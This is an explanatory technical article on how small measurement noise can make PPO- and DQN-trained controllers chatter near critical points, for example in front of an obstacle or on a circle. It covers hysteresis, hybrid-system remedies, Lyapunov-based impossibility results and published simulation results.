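# Robustness of reinforcement-learning controllers to small measurement noise, and how to test it in closed loop

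## Background: feedback control, learned policies and measurement noise

A vehicle heading for a target has to pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a controller by trial and error, can produce a controller that reliably steers the vehicle past the obstacle when the position measurements are exact, but small errors in those measurements can make the same controller drive the vehicle straight into it.

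As de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw explain in *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), arbitrarily small measurement noise can keep a vehicle heading toward an obstacle when it is near the line where its controller switches between steering left and steering right. The controller steers left when the vehicle is measured to the left of the line, and right when it is measured to the right. If the vehicle is just left of the line but the measurement puts it just to the right, the controller steers right and the vehicle crosses the line. If the next error has the opposite sign, the controller steers left. The turns cancel, and the vehicle keeps moving toward the obstacle.

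A controller is robust to measurement noise if the system it controls keeps a stated property, such as reaching the target without a collision, even when the measurements have errors up to a given size. Tests with exact measurements do not detect a lack of this robustness.

### The feedback loop

In feedback control, a sensor measures the state z of the controlled system, which for a simple vehicle is its position. The policy π is the rule that turns this measurement into an action u. The system applies this action unchanged until the next measurement, one sampling time Δt later. The controller and the controlled system form a closed loop because each action changes the state and therefore the next measurement.

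The motion follows the equation ż = f(z, u), where ż is the rate of change of z over time. In the obstacle problem that de Priester and colleagues simulate, the vehicle always moves forward at speed 1, and the action is its sideways speed, which can take five values from −1 to 1. They approximate the motion over one sampling time by multiplying the rate of change by the sampling time and adding the result to the current state.

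Measurement noise enters this loop at one place only. In *MultiHyRL* (2024), a later paper on vehicles among several obstacles, de Priester, Bell and colleagues write the perturbed state as z′ = z + m, where m is the error, and compute everything that the policy receives from z′. The motion still depends on the true z. One step of the noisy closed loop is therefore

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + f(zₖ, π(zₖ + mₖ)) · Δt.

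The error mₖ appears only inside π, so it can affect the vehicle only by changing the action. If the policy gives the same action for zₖ and zₖ + mₖ, the error has no effect on that step. A chipped propeller on a quadrotor, by contrast, changes f.

Small measurement errors can keep the vehicle in the obstacle's path. Suppose y is the vehicle's sideways position, the obstacle is centred on y = 0, and the policy steers left (u = 1) when the measured y is zero or more and right (u = −1) otherwise. The vehicle starts at y = 0.02, with Δt = 0.05. An error of −0.03 makes the measurement −0.01, so the vehicle steers right and reaches y = −0.03. An error of +0.04 then makes the measurement 0.01, so the vehicle steers left and returns to y = 0.02, now 0.1 further forward. If these two errors keep alternating, the vehicle never leaves the obstacle's path. With exact measurements, it would have reached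 y = 0.52 after ten steps. Rapid switching between opposing actions, or between opposing policies, is called chattering.

Noise of magnitude ε means that the size of m is at most ε at every moment, and "size" must be defined each time. For example, an error of 0.1 in each of two coordinates has a Euclidean norm (straight-line length) of about 0.14, while an error of 0.1 in an angle is a different kind of quantity.

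### Policies from PPO and DQN

In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … of all later rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists delayed consequences among the difficulties of such problems. In the obstacle problem of de Priester and colleagues, for example, a turn now decides whether there is a collision later. The reward in that problem is the same at mirror-image positions to the left and right of the centre line, so mirror-image routes around the obstacle have the same return. "Deep" refers to the neural network that represents the policy, or the quantities from which the policy follows.

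Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect data and using that data to adjust the network. The adjustment makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected from that state, and less probable if it turned out worse. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, for example 20%. This limits how far the policy moves from one round of training to the next, but not how much the action differs between two neighbouring states, which is what matters near the obstacle's centre line.

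For continuous actions, such as a steering speed anywhere between −1 and 1, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over actions, and training also sets the spread. The mean determines which action the controller favours, and the spread determines how strongly (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The spread makes the controller try different actions during training. After training, people commonly drop it and apply the mean. *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020) does this with policies trained by PPO. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, the software library used in the 2022 simulations, recommends trying it because it often improves performance. De Priester and colleagues, however, define their PPO policy as a random draw from the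 Gaussian. Anyone who reports a test near the centre line should say which version ran, because a random draw can push the system away from a place where the mean action would have left it.

A PPO policy is continuous when it uses the mean as its action. The network in the original PPO experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units with a smooth activation function. A composition of smooth functions has no jumps, and clipping the output to the permitted range does not introduce any. A small enough change in the measurement therefore always produces a small change in the action. How small the change must be depends on how steep the function is, and training can make it very steep. If the measurement varies continuously, the action cannot go from +1 to −1 without passing through every value in between, including zero.

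The deep Q-network (DQN) of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) estimates, for each action u in a finite list, the return Q(z, u) to expect after taking u in state z and acting well from then on. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the largest estimate in the next state. During training, the controller usually takes the action with the largest Q and occasionally takes a random one. After training, it takes the action with the largest Q.

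The Q-values vary continuously with the state, but the action with the highest Q-value can change abruptly. Suppose that at y = 0.01 steering left has a value of 0.71 and steering right 0.70, and that at y = −0.01 these values are swapped. Between the two states, each estimate changes by only 0.01, but the action switches from one extreme to the other. A measurement error has the same effect as real movement because the network cannot distinguish between them.

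Both kinds of policy are memoryless when their only input is the current measurement, so the same measurement gives the same action, or the same distribution of actions, whatever happened before. Neither algorithm requires this. The 2013 DQN work used the whole sequence of observations and actions up to the present as the state, and Stable-Baselines3 recommends feeding in a history of observations for systems with a delay between action and observation. The vehicle in the opening example has no such history, so its action cannot depend on whether it was steering left a moment ago.

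### Stability and critical points

The usual formal goal for a controller of this sort is asymptotic stability of the target, which means that runs starting near the target stay near it and converge to it. Staying near means that, for any distance r > 0, every run that starts close enough to the target always remains within r of it. The stability is global if runs converge to the target from every starting state.

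Convergence alone is not enough, because a target can attract every run without being stable. Suppose a policy always moves a point clockwise around a circle and slows it to a halt at the target. Every run reaches the target, but one that starts slightly past it first travels almost the whole way round. Turning in the shorter direction fixes this but creates a new difficulty at the point opposite the target, where both directions are equally short.

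That opposite point is a critical point, which is a state near which the closed loop can move off in opposite directions. De Priester and colleagues define critical points formally by dividing the state space into two parts, M₀ and M₁, which together cover it and share only the critical points. Close to each critical point there must be one starting state from which the run stays in M₀ forever and another from which it stays in M₁. On the circle, the parts are the two halves. For the vehicle, they are the regions from which it passes the obstacle on the left and on the right, and the critical points lie in front of the obstacle. A robot arm that has to put an object into one of two equally distant boxes also has a critical point, halfway between them, and the *MultiHyRL* paper describes how noise can keep such an arm from settling on either box.

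With measurement noise, a controller never knows the system's exact position, so it cannot in general bring the system to rest exactly at the target. The realistic requirement is that runs end up in a small region around the target and stay there, and that this region shrinks as the noise decreases.

### Hysteresis and hybrid systems

A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 °C and off above it has a simple version of the vehicle's problem. When the room is at 20 °C, a sensor error of a tenth of a degree is enough to switch the heater on or off, and the next error can switch it back. Ordinary thermostats avoid this by using two thresholds. The heater comes on at 19 °C, goes off at 21 °C, and stays in its current state in between. Whether it is on at 20 °C therefore depends on which threshold the temperature reached last. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

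This requires the controller to remember one value, on or off. A vehicle could likewise store "left" or "right" and keep to that choice until its measured position is on the wrong side by some margin, which must depend on the size of the noise.

A stored value changes in jumps, while temperatures and positions change smoothly. A hybrid system is a mathematical model that has room for both. In *Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics* (2009), a tutorial that puts particular weight on robustness to measurement error, Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel describe such a system by four objects:

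ẋ = F(x) while x is in C, and x⁺ = G(x) when x is in D.

Here x is the full state, including stored values, and x⁺ is its value immediately after a jump. The flow set C contains the states in which x may change continuously, and the flow map F gives the rate of that change. The jump set D contains the states in which x may change instantly, and the jump map G gives the new value.

For the thermostat, x = (T, q), where T is the temperature and q is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off.

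| Part | Thermostat with thresholds at 19 °C and 21 °C |
| --- | --- |
| Flow set C | q = 1 and T ≤ 21, or q = 0 and T ≥ 19 |
| Flow map F | T rises or falls according to the heating and the heat loss; q stays constant |
| Jump set D | q = 1 and T ≥ 21, or q = 0 and T ≤ 19 |
| Jump map G | T stays the same; q changes from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 |

The stored value q is the logic variable. In the hybrid controllers of de Priester and colleagues, q indicates which of two learned policies is active, one for each way round. A jump switches q to the other value without moving the vehicle. When measurements are noisy, the controller must use z + m rather than z to decide whether to jump, so noise can affect the switching as well as the action.

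The same scheme covers sampling. A timer runs while the vehicle moves, and when the timer reaches Δt, a jump resets it and updates the action. The *MultiHyRL* simulations also model their sampled controllers as hybrid systems.

### One measurement and the whole run

The question of whether a policy is robust can mean two things. The single-step question is how far π(z + m) is from π(z) when the measurement of one state is off by m. The closed-loop question is whether the run still reaches its target when every measurement may be off by up to ε. The single-step question is far easier to check, but its answer does not settle the closed-loop question. The example of a cart on a straight track shows why.

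The cart's position is y and its velocity is the action u, between −1 and 1. The sampling time is 0.05 and the noise is at most 0.1. Suppose the cart has to stop at y = 0, and the policy sends it towards zero at full speed: u = −1 when the measured position is zero or more, and u = 1 otherwise. Near zero, this policy does very badly in a single-step test, because the slightest measurement error can reverse the action. In closed loop, however, the cart still ends up within 0.15 of the target and stays there. When it is more than 0.1 from zero, the noise cannot change the sign of the measurement, so it always moves the right way. Within that distance it can take wrong steps of length 0.05, even several in a row, but it turns back once it is more than 0.1 away.

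Now suppose the cart can leave the track at either end, y = −1 or y = 1, and the policy is u = measured position. A measurement error changes the action by exactly its own size, so the policy does not amplify it. With exact measurements, a cart starting at y = 0.05 moves 5% farther from the middle at each step and leaves the track after 62 steps. With a constant error of −0.05, the measured position is zero, so the action is zero and the cart stays at 0.05 forever, even though the error has changed the action by only one fortieth of its full range.

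The two cases differ in what happens near y = 0. When the cart has to stop there, the policy sends it back before wrong steps can carry it far. If the cart has to leave, however, y = 0 is a critical point and the push away from it is tiny nearby, so an equally tiny error cancels it. A single-step test doesn't show which of these situations the policy is in.

### What a robustness guarantee has to specify

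"Robust to noise of magnitude 0.05" is too incomplete to prove or refute. A complete claim for the vehicle might be the following. The vehicle advances at speed 1 and moves sideways at speed u, with a sampling time of 0.05. For every start at forward position 0 and sideways position between −0.5 and 0.5, and for every sequence of errors of absolute size at most 0.05 in the sideways measurement, the vehicle does not touch the obstacle during the first 3 units of time. This claim is false for the steering rule in the hand calculation above, because the alternating errors of −0.03 and +0.04 make the vehicle touch the obstacle within that time.

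A robustness claim has five parts: a property, a set of permitted noise signals, a set of starting states, a time horizon and a model. Changing any of them makes it a different claim.

The property is perhaps the easiest to get wrong. In the 2022 simulations the vehicle cannot slow down, and chattering ends in a crash. In *MultiHyRL* the policy also controls the forward speed, and chattering can leave the vehicle stuck in front of the obstacle. A vehicle that stays stuck would still satisfy a guarantee against collisions. The noise set needs a bound, a definition of size, and a decision on whether the errors may depend on the state. A guarantee "for every sequence" of errors covers those chosen by an opponent who knows where the vehicle is. If the errors are independent random draws, the natural claim is a probability, which is weaker.

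A coarse selection of starting states can miss failures near a critical point, because those failures can occupy a thin strip. A run that has not collided by the end of the time horizon may still collide later, and a run that has not arrived by then may only be slow. A proof that assumes continuous measurement does not automatically apply to a controller that measures every 0.05 units of time, and results for either case do not cover a real vehicle with inertia that the equations leave out.

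Published claims are seldom complete in this sense. For *MultiHyRL*, de Priester and colleagues state that the hybrid system is robust against chattering caused by noise of ε on the perceived position if the overlap between the regions of its two policies is wider than ε. This claim specifies a property and a noise size, but it does not cover whether the vehicle arrives or misses the obstacle. Those outcomes depend on how good the two learned policies are and would need separate evidence.

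The robustness margin for a stated property of the closed loop is the noise magnitude up to which that property still holds. One controller can have several margins. For example, its margin for avoiding the obstacle may be larger than its margin for stopping within 0.1 of the target.

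## Why a controller without memory can be held in place by small noise

Part of a memoryless controller's weakness near a critical point comes from the task, so more training may not be enough to fix it. On a circle or around an obstacle, no memoryless policy with no limit on how often it measures can make its target globally stable and keep it so under small measurement errors. Slower sampling can restore robustness.

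### The second stopping point on a circle

De Priester and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point that moves around a circle and has to stop at a target. Its angular velocity u is between −1 and 1, and positive u means counterclockwise motion.

If a continuous policy makes the target asymptotically stable, the action must be negative at some angles just counterclockwise of the target. Otherwise a point starting there could reach the target only by travelling the long way round, which stability rules out. For the same reason, the action must be positive at some angles just clockwise of the target. Because the policy is continuous, the action must be zero somewhere between these angles on the arc that avoids the target. A run that starts at that zero never leaves, even with exact measurements, so no continuous policy can make the target globally asymptotically stable. Sontag uses this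 argument in *Stability and Stabilization* for a simplified shopping cart that can move only along circles through its target.

A continuous controller that makes the target stable must have a second zero, whatever the reward. De Priester and colleagues connect critical points with symmetric rewards, but symmetry explains only why the second zero lies opposite the target. A reward that favoured clockwise travel could move it, perhaps to just past the target.

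A similar argument applies to the vehicle and its obstacle. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) considers a driver who approaches a tree in the middle of the road without slowing down. If the car's motion depends continuously on where it starts, so does its sideways position when it reaches the tree. A car that starts far to the left passes on the left and one that starts far to the right passes on the right, so a car that starts somewhere in between hits the tree. Because the tree has width, this happens for a whole interval of starting positions. The driver could avoid the decision by always passing on the right, but Lamport points out that this fails when the tree stands at the right-hand edge of the road. A driver who can brake need never hit the tree, but may wait in front of it for an arbitrarily long time.

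If the vehicle can move in every direction, the obstruction follows from a theorem of John Milnor, which Sontag applies to a dog that must get around an obstacle to reach a cat. In a smooth closed-loop system, the set of starting points that converge to a stable point must have the shape of a whole plane or space, without holes. Intuitively, if a ring of starting points surrounds the obstacle, a continuous policy would have to move the ring without tearing it and eventually shrink it into a small disc around the target. The ring cannot shrink this way without crossing the obstacle.

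### How long the closed loop stays near the critical point

A single start from which the system never moves would hardly matter in practice. The starts close to it matter more. Let x be the distance from the critical point, and suppose the policy moves the system away at speed kx, where k measures how steeply the action changes. Then x grows as x₀eᵏᵗ from its initial value x₀, and the time needed to reach distance 1 is

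(1/k) ln(1/x₀).

Starting ten times closer adds 2.3/k to the escape time. The cart that had to leave its track had k = 1 and started at 0.05, so the formula gives an escape time of 3.0 units. The cart took 62 steps, or 3.1 units, and the small difference comes from sampling.

Training can make k large. After time T, only runs that started within e^(−kT) of the critical point are still less than 1 away from it. For T = 3, this starting distance is 0.05 when k = 1, but about 10⁻¹³ when k = 10. Lamport describes the same exponential decline in computer circuits that must decide whether another device has set a flag. Engineers make the chance that the circuit is still undecided negligible by giving it a little more time.

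Measurement noise removes most of this benefit. With an error m, the speed becomes k(x + m), which is zero when m = −x, whatever the value of k. If the error can depend on the state and be as large as ε in absolute value, noise can hold the system at any starting point within ε of the critical point. Farther away, x + m always has the same sign as x, so the system keeps moving outwards. A steeper policy shrinks the strip of slow starts exponentially, but the strip in which noise can hold the system remains 2ε wide.

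### Reversing the choice of a discontinuous policy

A policy that switches abruptly need not have a second zero. On the circle, it can turn the shorter way at full speed and always choose clockwise at the point opposite the target. With exact measurements, every run then reaches the target. Malisoff, Krichman and Sontag prove a much more general result, which covers circles and other curved spaces, in *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds*. If suitable actions can bring a system to its target from every start without large detours, some policy, possibly discontinuous, stabilises the target globally, provided the controller measures often enough and holds each action until the next measurement.

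Measurement errors near the switching point make this policy fail the same way the vehicle's steering rule does. Sontag illustrates this with the circle.

An opponent who sees the state can reverse the policy's choice at every step. Let x now be the signed distance from the critical point. The opponent picks an error opposite in sign to x and slightly larger in magnitude, so every measurement falls on the wrong side of the critical point. Every action then sends the system back toward that point, and the system chatters around it.

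A more complicated policy does not help if its action still depends only on the current state. For continuous-time systems, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that no such policy, continuous or discontinuous, can robustly bring the system from every starting point to a target past an obstacle. No such policy can robustly stabilise a disconnected set of points either, which is the situation of the robot arm with two boxes. Arbitrarily small, piecewise-constant noise can keep the system away from its target.

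### What a smooth control-Lyapunov function would provide

Some systems do have memoryless policies that tolerate small errors. Lyapunov functions explain the difference.

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and strictly decreasing along every run. It works like the height of a landscape in which every run goes downhill to the target. A control-Lyapunov function does not presuppose a policy. It requires only that, at every state z other than the target, some available action u makes V decrease:

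∇V(z) · f(z, u) < 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, the list of its slopes in each direction, and f gives the rate of change of the state. In an unbounded space, V must also grow without limit as the state moves farther from the target.

Suppose V is smooth, meaning its gradient is continuous, and the policy picks an action that decreases V at the measured state z + m. If m is small enough, the gradient and the motion that the action produces are almost the same at the true state z, so the action also decreases V there. Sontag points out that this argument does not need a continuous policy. The action may jump from one extreme to the other, as long as either extreme decreases V on both sides of the jump.

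No smooth V on the circle can meet the condition. Any continuous function on a circle has a highest point, and a smooth function has zero slope there. V changes at a rate equal to its slope times u, so no action decreases V at that point. The shorter angular distance to the target is a natural candidate for V, but it has a sharp peak opposite the target. Moving in either direction from the peak decreases V, but the slope has opposite signs on the two sides. If an error moves the measurement across the peak, the policy picks the action that increases V at the true state.

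Sontag reports a theorem, proved with Yuri Ledyaev, that makes this observation an exact criterion for systems in ordinary Euclidean space. A memoryless policy that is robust to small measurement and actuator errors exists if and only if the system has a control-Lyapunov function V with a continuous gradient. Discontinuous policies can tolerate small actuator errors, which change the action after the policy has computed it, so the main difficulty is measurement error. The simplified shopping cart fails the criterion because a smooth V would again have a highest point on each of the cart's circles.

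In this theorem, "robust" means that, given a bounded region of starting states and a neighbourhood of the target, a single positive noise bound, in the Euclidean norm, works for every sufficiently short sampling time. The bound may not shrink as the controller samples faster.

Mayhew and Teel (2011), in *On the topological structure of attraction basins for differential inclusions*, give another argument that covers the circle itself. Near a switching boundary, tiny measurement errors can make the controller act as if the state were on either side, and rapid alternation can produce any average of the two velocities, including zero. A differential inclusion can model this because it allows a set of velocities at each state. Mayhew and Teel prove that if a target is globally asymptotically stable for a suitably regular differential inclusion, then it is also globally asymptotically stable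 for some smooth differential equation. A robust discontinuous policy on the circle would therefore imply that such a smooth equation exists there, which is impossible because its velocity would also be zero at a second point, and a system started at that point would never reach the target.

A policy without memory is vulnerable to small measurement noise on these tasks, but adding memory can make it robust. Prieur, Goebel and Teel (2007), in *Hybrid Feedback Control and Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, start from a memoryless policy that divides the state space into patches and make it robust by adding a stored discrete value.

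### How small "arbitrarily small" noise can be

De Priester and colleagues write that failures of this kind can arise under arbitrarily small measurement noise. Whether this is true for a controller that measures at intervals depends on the policy. The hand calculation that follows is not from their paper.

Let a system move at speed v near a critical point at x = 0. Every Δt, the controller measures x + m, where m is the measurement noise. It moves the system in the positive direction if the measurement is zero or more, and in the negative direction otherwise. The policy is u = sign(x + m), with sign(0) = 1, and each step has length vΔt.

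Noise of absolute size at most ε can cause a wrong step only while x is within ε of zero. Farther out, the measurement has the correct sign and each step increases the distance. To hold the system near zero forever, noise must therefore keep every position between −ε and ε. Successive positions are vΔt apart, so the interval's length, 2ε, must be at least vΔt. If the two are exactly equal, the positions would have to alternate between +ε and −ε. At +ε the measurement cannot be negative, so the system moves outwards and escapes. Noise can hold the system only if

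ε > vΔt/2.

Any ε larger than vΔt/2 is enough to hold the system in place from some starting positions. Suppose the system starts at +vΔt/2. An error slightly below −vΔt/2 makes the measurement negative, so the system moves to −vΔt/2. An error of +vΔt/2 then makes the next measurement zero, so the system moves back. Repeating these two errors keeps the system alternating between the two positions forever.

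For v = 1 and Δt = 0.05, the threshold is 0.025. The errors of −0.03 and +0.04 that kept the vehicle in the obstacle's path were both larger than this in magnitude. With errors of at most 0.02, noise could have caused at most one wrong step. That step would have taken the vehicle across the line to a point at least 0.03 away from it, and the vehicle would then have moved steadily outwards.

Just above the threshold, the noise can hold the system only from certain starting points. With ε = 0.03, x must start between about 0.02 and 0.03 from the critical point, on either side. A system that starts exactly at the critical point moves 0.05 away in one step and escapes.

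Arbitrarily small noise can hold this policy in place only if the sampling time can shrink too. For any ε above zero, noise of size ε can hold the system when Δt is below 2ε/v, but at a fixed Δt, noise below vΔt/2 cannot. The theorem of Ledyaev and Sontag covers the case where Δt can shrink, since it requires a single noise bound that remains valid as sampling gets faster.

A continuous policy has no such threshold, because the error m = −x stops the system however long the sampling time is. The phrase is therefore literally correct on the circle for a PPO policy that applies its mean action, provided the system starts within ε of the critical point. But if the policy is very steep, the error has to cancel x almost exactly. A policy that goes from u = −1 to u = 1 while the measurement changes by 0.001 behaves almost like the abrupt one unless the noise puts the measurement within that narrow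 range.

DQN policies can fall between these cases because the permitted sideways speeds in the obstacle problem of de Priester and colleagues include 0 and 0.5 as well as 1. If a policy switches between −0.5 and 0.5 at the centre line, the threshold at Δt = 0.05 falls to 0.0125. If it chooses 0 in a strip around the line, noise only has to keep the measurement inside that strip.

### Slower sampling as a short memory

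Sontag's survey contains a theorem that guarantees robustness, with the same dependence on sampling time. It applies to systems that can be steered to the target from every starting state. For each bounded set of starting states and each neighbourhood of the target, there is a policy that brings the system from any of those states into the neighbourhood and keeps it there, provided that the longest gap between measurements is at most some limit δ and the Euclidean norm of the error is at most κ times the shortest gap, where κ is a positive constant. In the hand calculation, noise cannot hold the system in place as long as ε is at most v/2 times Δt, so v/2 corresponds to κ.

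Over one sampling interval, the policy's action decreases a Lyapunov-type function by an amount proportional to the interval's length. Measurement error changes the function's values at the beginning and end of the interval by an amount that depends on the size of the error. If the interval is long enough relative to this change, the decrease is larger and the system still makes progress. This argument works even if the function is not smooth at every point.

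On the circle, Sontag suggests keeping the chosen direction for a minimum time, even if it may be the wrong one, until the system is far enough from the switching point for the next measurement to be reliable. At speed v, a system that starts within ε of the switching point must keep its direction for slightly more than 2ε/v to guarantee that it ends up more than ε away on the chosen side. This minimum time is equivalent to the threshold. The method requires a known upper bound on the measurement error.

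Holding an action for an interval is a form of memory, because the controller keeps applying its earlier decision even if the system crosses the line in the meantime. Sontag therefore describes this strategy as a hybrid controller that requires memory. A sampled policy is memoryless only in the sense that it chooses each new action from the current measurement alone.

Sontag's *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors* shows that if any controller can stabilise a system, even one with memory or one that changes over time, then sampling at a "slow enough" rate can stabilise it in a way that tolerates small measurement errors. The stabilisation is semiglobal, meaning the designer fixes a bounded set of starting states in advance, and practical, meaning runs end near the target instead of exactly at it.

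Slowing down an existing policy does not always achieve this. A continuous policy that outputs zero at the critical point would only hold that zero action for longer. The action during the interval must be strong enough to move the system out of the range where noise can reverse the decision.

Longer intervals also delay the controller's reactions and reduce its accuracy at the target. At speed 1, noise of 0.1 in the sideways measurement, the magnitude in the 2022 simulations, requires a sampling time of at least 0.2. The vehicle then travels 0.2 forward between measurements, and it may have to react to something within that distance. The cart that had to stop at y = 0 stayed within 0.15 of it with a sampling time of 0.05 and noise of 0.1. With a sampling time of 0.2, the same calculation guarantees only that the cart stays within 0.3.

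*Results on robust stabilization of asymptotically controllable systems by hybrid feedback* (Prieur, Goebel and Teel) describes measurement errors as probably the most troublesome kind of error. For example, earlier designers had to adjust the sampling rate to the errors they allowed. If the noise varied, the sampling rate would have to suit the worst possible noise, even when the measurements were good.

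### From one bad noise signal to real noise

These impossibility proofs show that, for every memoryless policy, there is a starting state and a permitted noise signal that together keep the system from reaching its target. No such policy can therefore be guaranteed to work for every permitted sequence of errors. The proofs do not give the probability of failure with a real sensor, whose errors seldom follow the true state as closely as the constructed signal does.

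With an abrupt policy, a constant measurement offset only moves the point where the policy switches, and the system still leaves that point as usual. With a continuous policy, the offset moves the point where the policy's output is zero, so the system stays forever only if it starts exactly at the new point.

Independent random errors rarely follow the required pattern when their maximum size is only slightly above the threshold. Suppose the errors are uniformly distributed between −0.03 and 0.03, the step length is 0.05 and the system is at +0.025. The measurement is then negative, causing a wrong step, with probability 1/12, and the probability of twenty wrong steps in a row is about 3 in 10²². If the errors instead range from −0.1 to 0.1, the probability of a wrong step from the same place is 3/8, and several in a row are not unusual.

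Some positive results depend on excluding the alternating signals. *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization* considers discontinuous policies without a stored value and allows only errors with small total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of all changes in the error over time. An error that alternates between −0.026 and 0.026 adds 0.052 to this sum at every step, so it soon exceeds any such limit. A small offset that drifts slowly in one direction may stay within it. The proof does not establish whether a given sensor's error meets this condition.

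Randomness can even help a system leave a critical point. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) proposes adding noise to the closed-loop motion on purpose, and obtains a probabilistic form of global stability with a smooth construction. Lamport is more sceptical that noise can remedy indecision. Random vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball starts in a random position, they are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. The two positions are compatible, because Lamport asks whether a decision comes before a deadline, while the 2026 paper is about where the system ends up in the long run. The vehicle with a fixed forward speed has a deadline, since it must be clear of the centre line before it reaches the obstacle.

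## Simulations in which trained PPO and DQN controllers fail

Simulations can show whether an ordinarily trained policy fails under noise of a particular size, which the impossibility proofs don't establish. De Priester and colleagues presented two such failures at the 2022 American Control Conference, one with PPO and one with DQN. In 2024, De Priester and colleagues followed with a larger set of simulations, in which a PPO policy steers a vehicle past up to ten obstacles.

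### PPO on the circle

In the circle task, the state is a point (x, y) at distance 1 from the origin. It moves according to

ẋ = −uy, ẏ = ux,

where the action u is again the angular velocity, between −1 and 1 radians per second. The target is (1, 0), at angle θ = 0. The reward is

R = −|θ|/π,

with θ between −π and π. It is 0 at the target and falls to −1 at the opposite point, (−1, 0).

This reward is the same at (x, y) and (x, −y), and that symmetry creates a critical point at (−1, 0). Suppose the moving point starts a small angle δ from (−1, 0), travels at full speed until it reaches the target, and all rewards count equally. The total penalty is (π − δ)²/(2π) for the shorter way and 2δ − δ²/π more for the longer way. For δ = 0.1, the totals are 1.47 and 1.67. The difference vanishes as δ goes to zero, and the opposite direction has the smaller penalty on the other side of (−1, 0), so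 the best policy reverses there. Discounting changes the totals but doesn't move the reversal, because mirror-image routes still have equal returns.

Stopping at (−1, 0) is never the best choice under this reward, so the reward would not explain a trained policy that stops there. The penalty is 1 per second for as long as the point stays there, and moving off in either direction reduces it immediately.

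The PPO policy moves the point clockwise from the upper half of the circle and counterclockwise from the lower half, at least roughly. De Priester and colleagues ran it for 4 seconds from three starts, with noise of magnitude 0.1 on the measured state. They do not say whether this limit applies to each coordinate or to the Euclidean norm. From (−0.81, 0.59) and (−0.95, −0.31), which are 0.63 and 0.31 radians from the critical point, the point went to the target. From (−1, 0), it was still near its start after 4 seconds, although at full speed it would have arrived in 3.1 seconds.

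A second set of runs used five starting points and noise of 0.1 radians on the angle. The PPO policy again got stuck when started at (−1, 0), and the other four starting points were all at least 0.31 radians from that point. This test is cleaner than adding noise to the coordinates because an error in the angle always gives another point on the circle. Errors of 0.1 in both coordinates can turn (−1, 0) into (−0.9, 0.1), which is not on the circle, so the action depends on how the network extrapolates.

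De Priester and colleagues attribute the stuck run from (−1, 0) to noise, which is plausible, but neither set of simulations includes a run from that start with exact measurements, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the noise caused. Suppose the policy's action is zero at a point 0.01 radians from the start and grows in proportion to the distance from that point, up to full speed. If the action rises by 10 per radian, a noise-free run reaches the target in about 3.3 seconds. If it rises by only 1 per radian, the system moves about half a radian in 4 seconds, so a plot of the noise-free run would also show it far from the target.

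### DQN in front of an obstacle

The vehicle in the DQN task starts at x = 0 and has a target at (3, 0), with an obstacle in between. Its forward speed is always 1, so a run lasts at most 3 units of time. Its sideways position y can range from −1.5 to 1.5, and its sideways speed is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is symmetric and greatest at the target, but the 2022 paper gives no formula for it.

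By symmetry, steering left and steering right at speed 1 from y = 0 have equal exact Q-values. Driving straight has no mirror-image counterpart, so it can be the single best action while the obstacle is far enough away. This may be why de Priester and colleagues locate the critical points around (0.4, 0) instead of at the starting line.

The trained policy steered the vehicle from starting positions y = 0.15, y = 0 and y = −0.15, with noise of magnitude 0.1 on the measurement of y. The vehicle passed the obstacle on the left when it started from y = 0.15 and on the right when it started from y = −0.15. When it started from y = 0, it hit the obstacle.

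The two successful runs started just far enough from y = 0 that the noise could not make the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side. At y = 0.15, an error of at most 0.1 leaves the measurement between 0.05 and 0.25, and the margin grows as the vehicle moves outwards. At y = 0, any error determines which side the vehicle appears to be on. The paper does not state the sampling time, but if it is below 0.2, noise of 0.1 can keep even a vehicle that always steers at full speed near y = 0. The crash therefore does not depend on an unusually fast controller.

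As in the circle task, there is no noise-free run from the middle start. A DQN policy that always chose zero sideways speed on the centre line would hit the obstacle even with exact measurements.

### PPO with a bird's-eye image

The 2024 simulations include noise-free runs. The vehicle moves forwards or backwards along its heading at a speed of up to 1, and turns at up to 1 radian per second. Its policy receives the distance to the target, the angle between its heading and the direction of the target, and a 64 × 64 black-and-white overhead image of the 2 × 2 area around the vehicle. The reward penalises distance from the target, facing away from it, and coming within 1 unit of an obstacle.

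De Priester and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 5,000,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or about 69 hours of simulated driving. The only obstacle was at (−2, 0), and the target was at (0, 0). This layout is symmetric about the line through the obstacle and the target, so a vehicle approaching the obstacle along that line has two equally good ways around it. After training, the controller applied the policy's mean action.

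The tests had more obstacles than the training, but they stood far enough apart that only one could appear in the image at a time. With four obstacles and exact measurements, the vehicle failed to pass an obstacle that it approached in the centre. With position noise of 0.1, it also chattered and got stuck in front of obstacles. The main tests used layouts of eight and ten obstacles and four noise settings:

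| Noise setting | Error in each position coordinate | Euclidean norm of position error | Resulting shift of the image | Error in heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position only | 0.2 | 0.28 | about 9 pixels | 0 |
| Heading only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 rad (17°) |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.07 | about 2 pixels | 0.1 rad (6°) |

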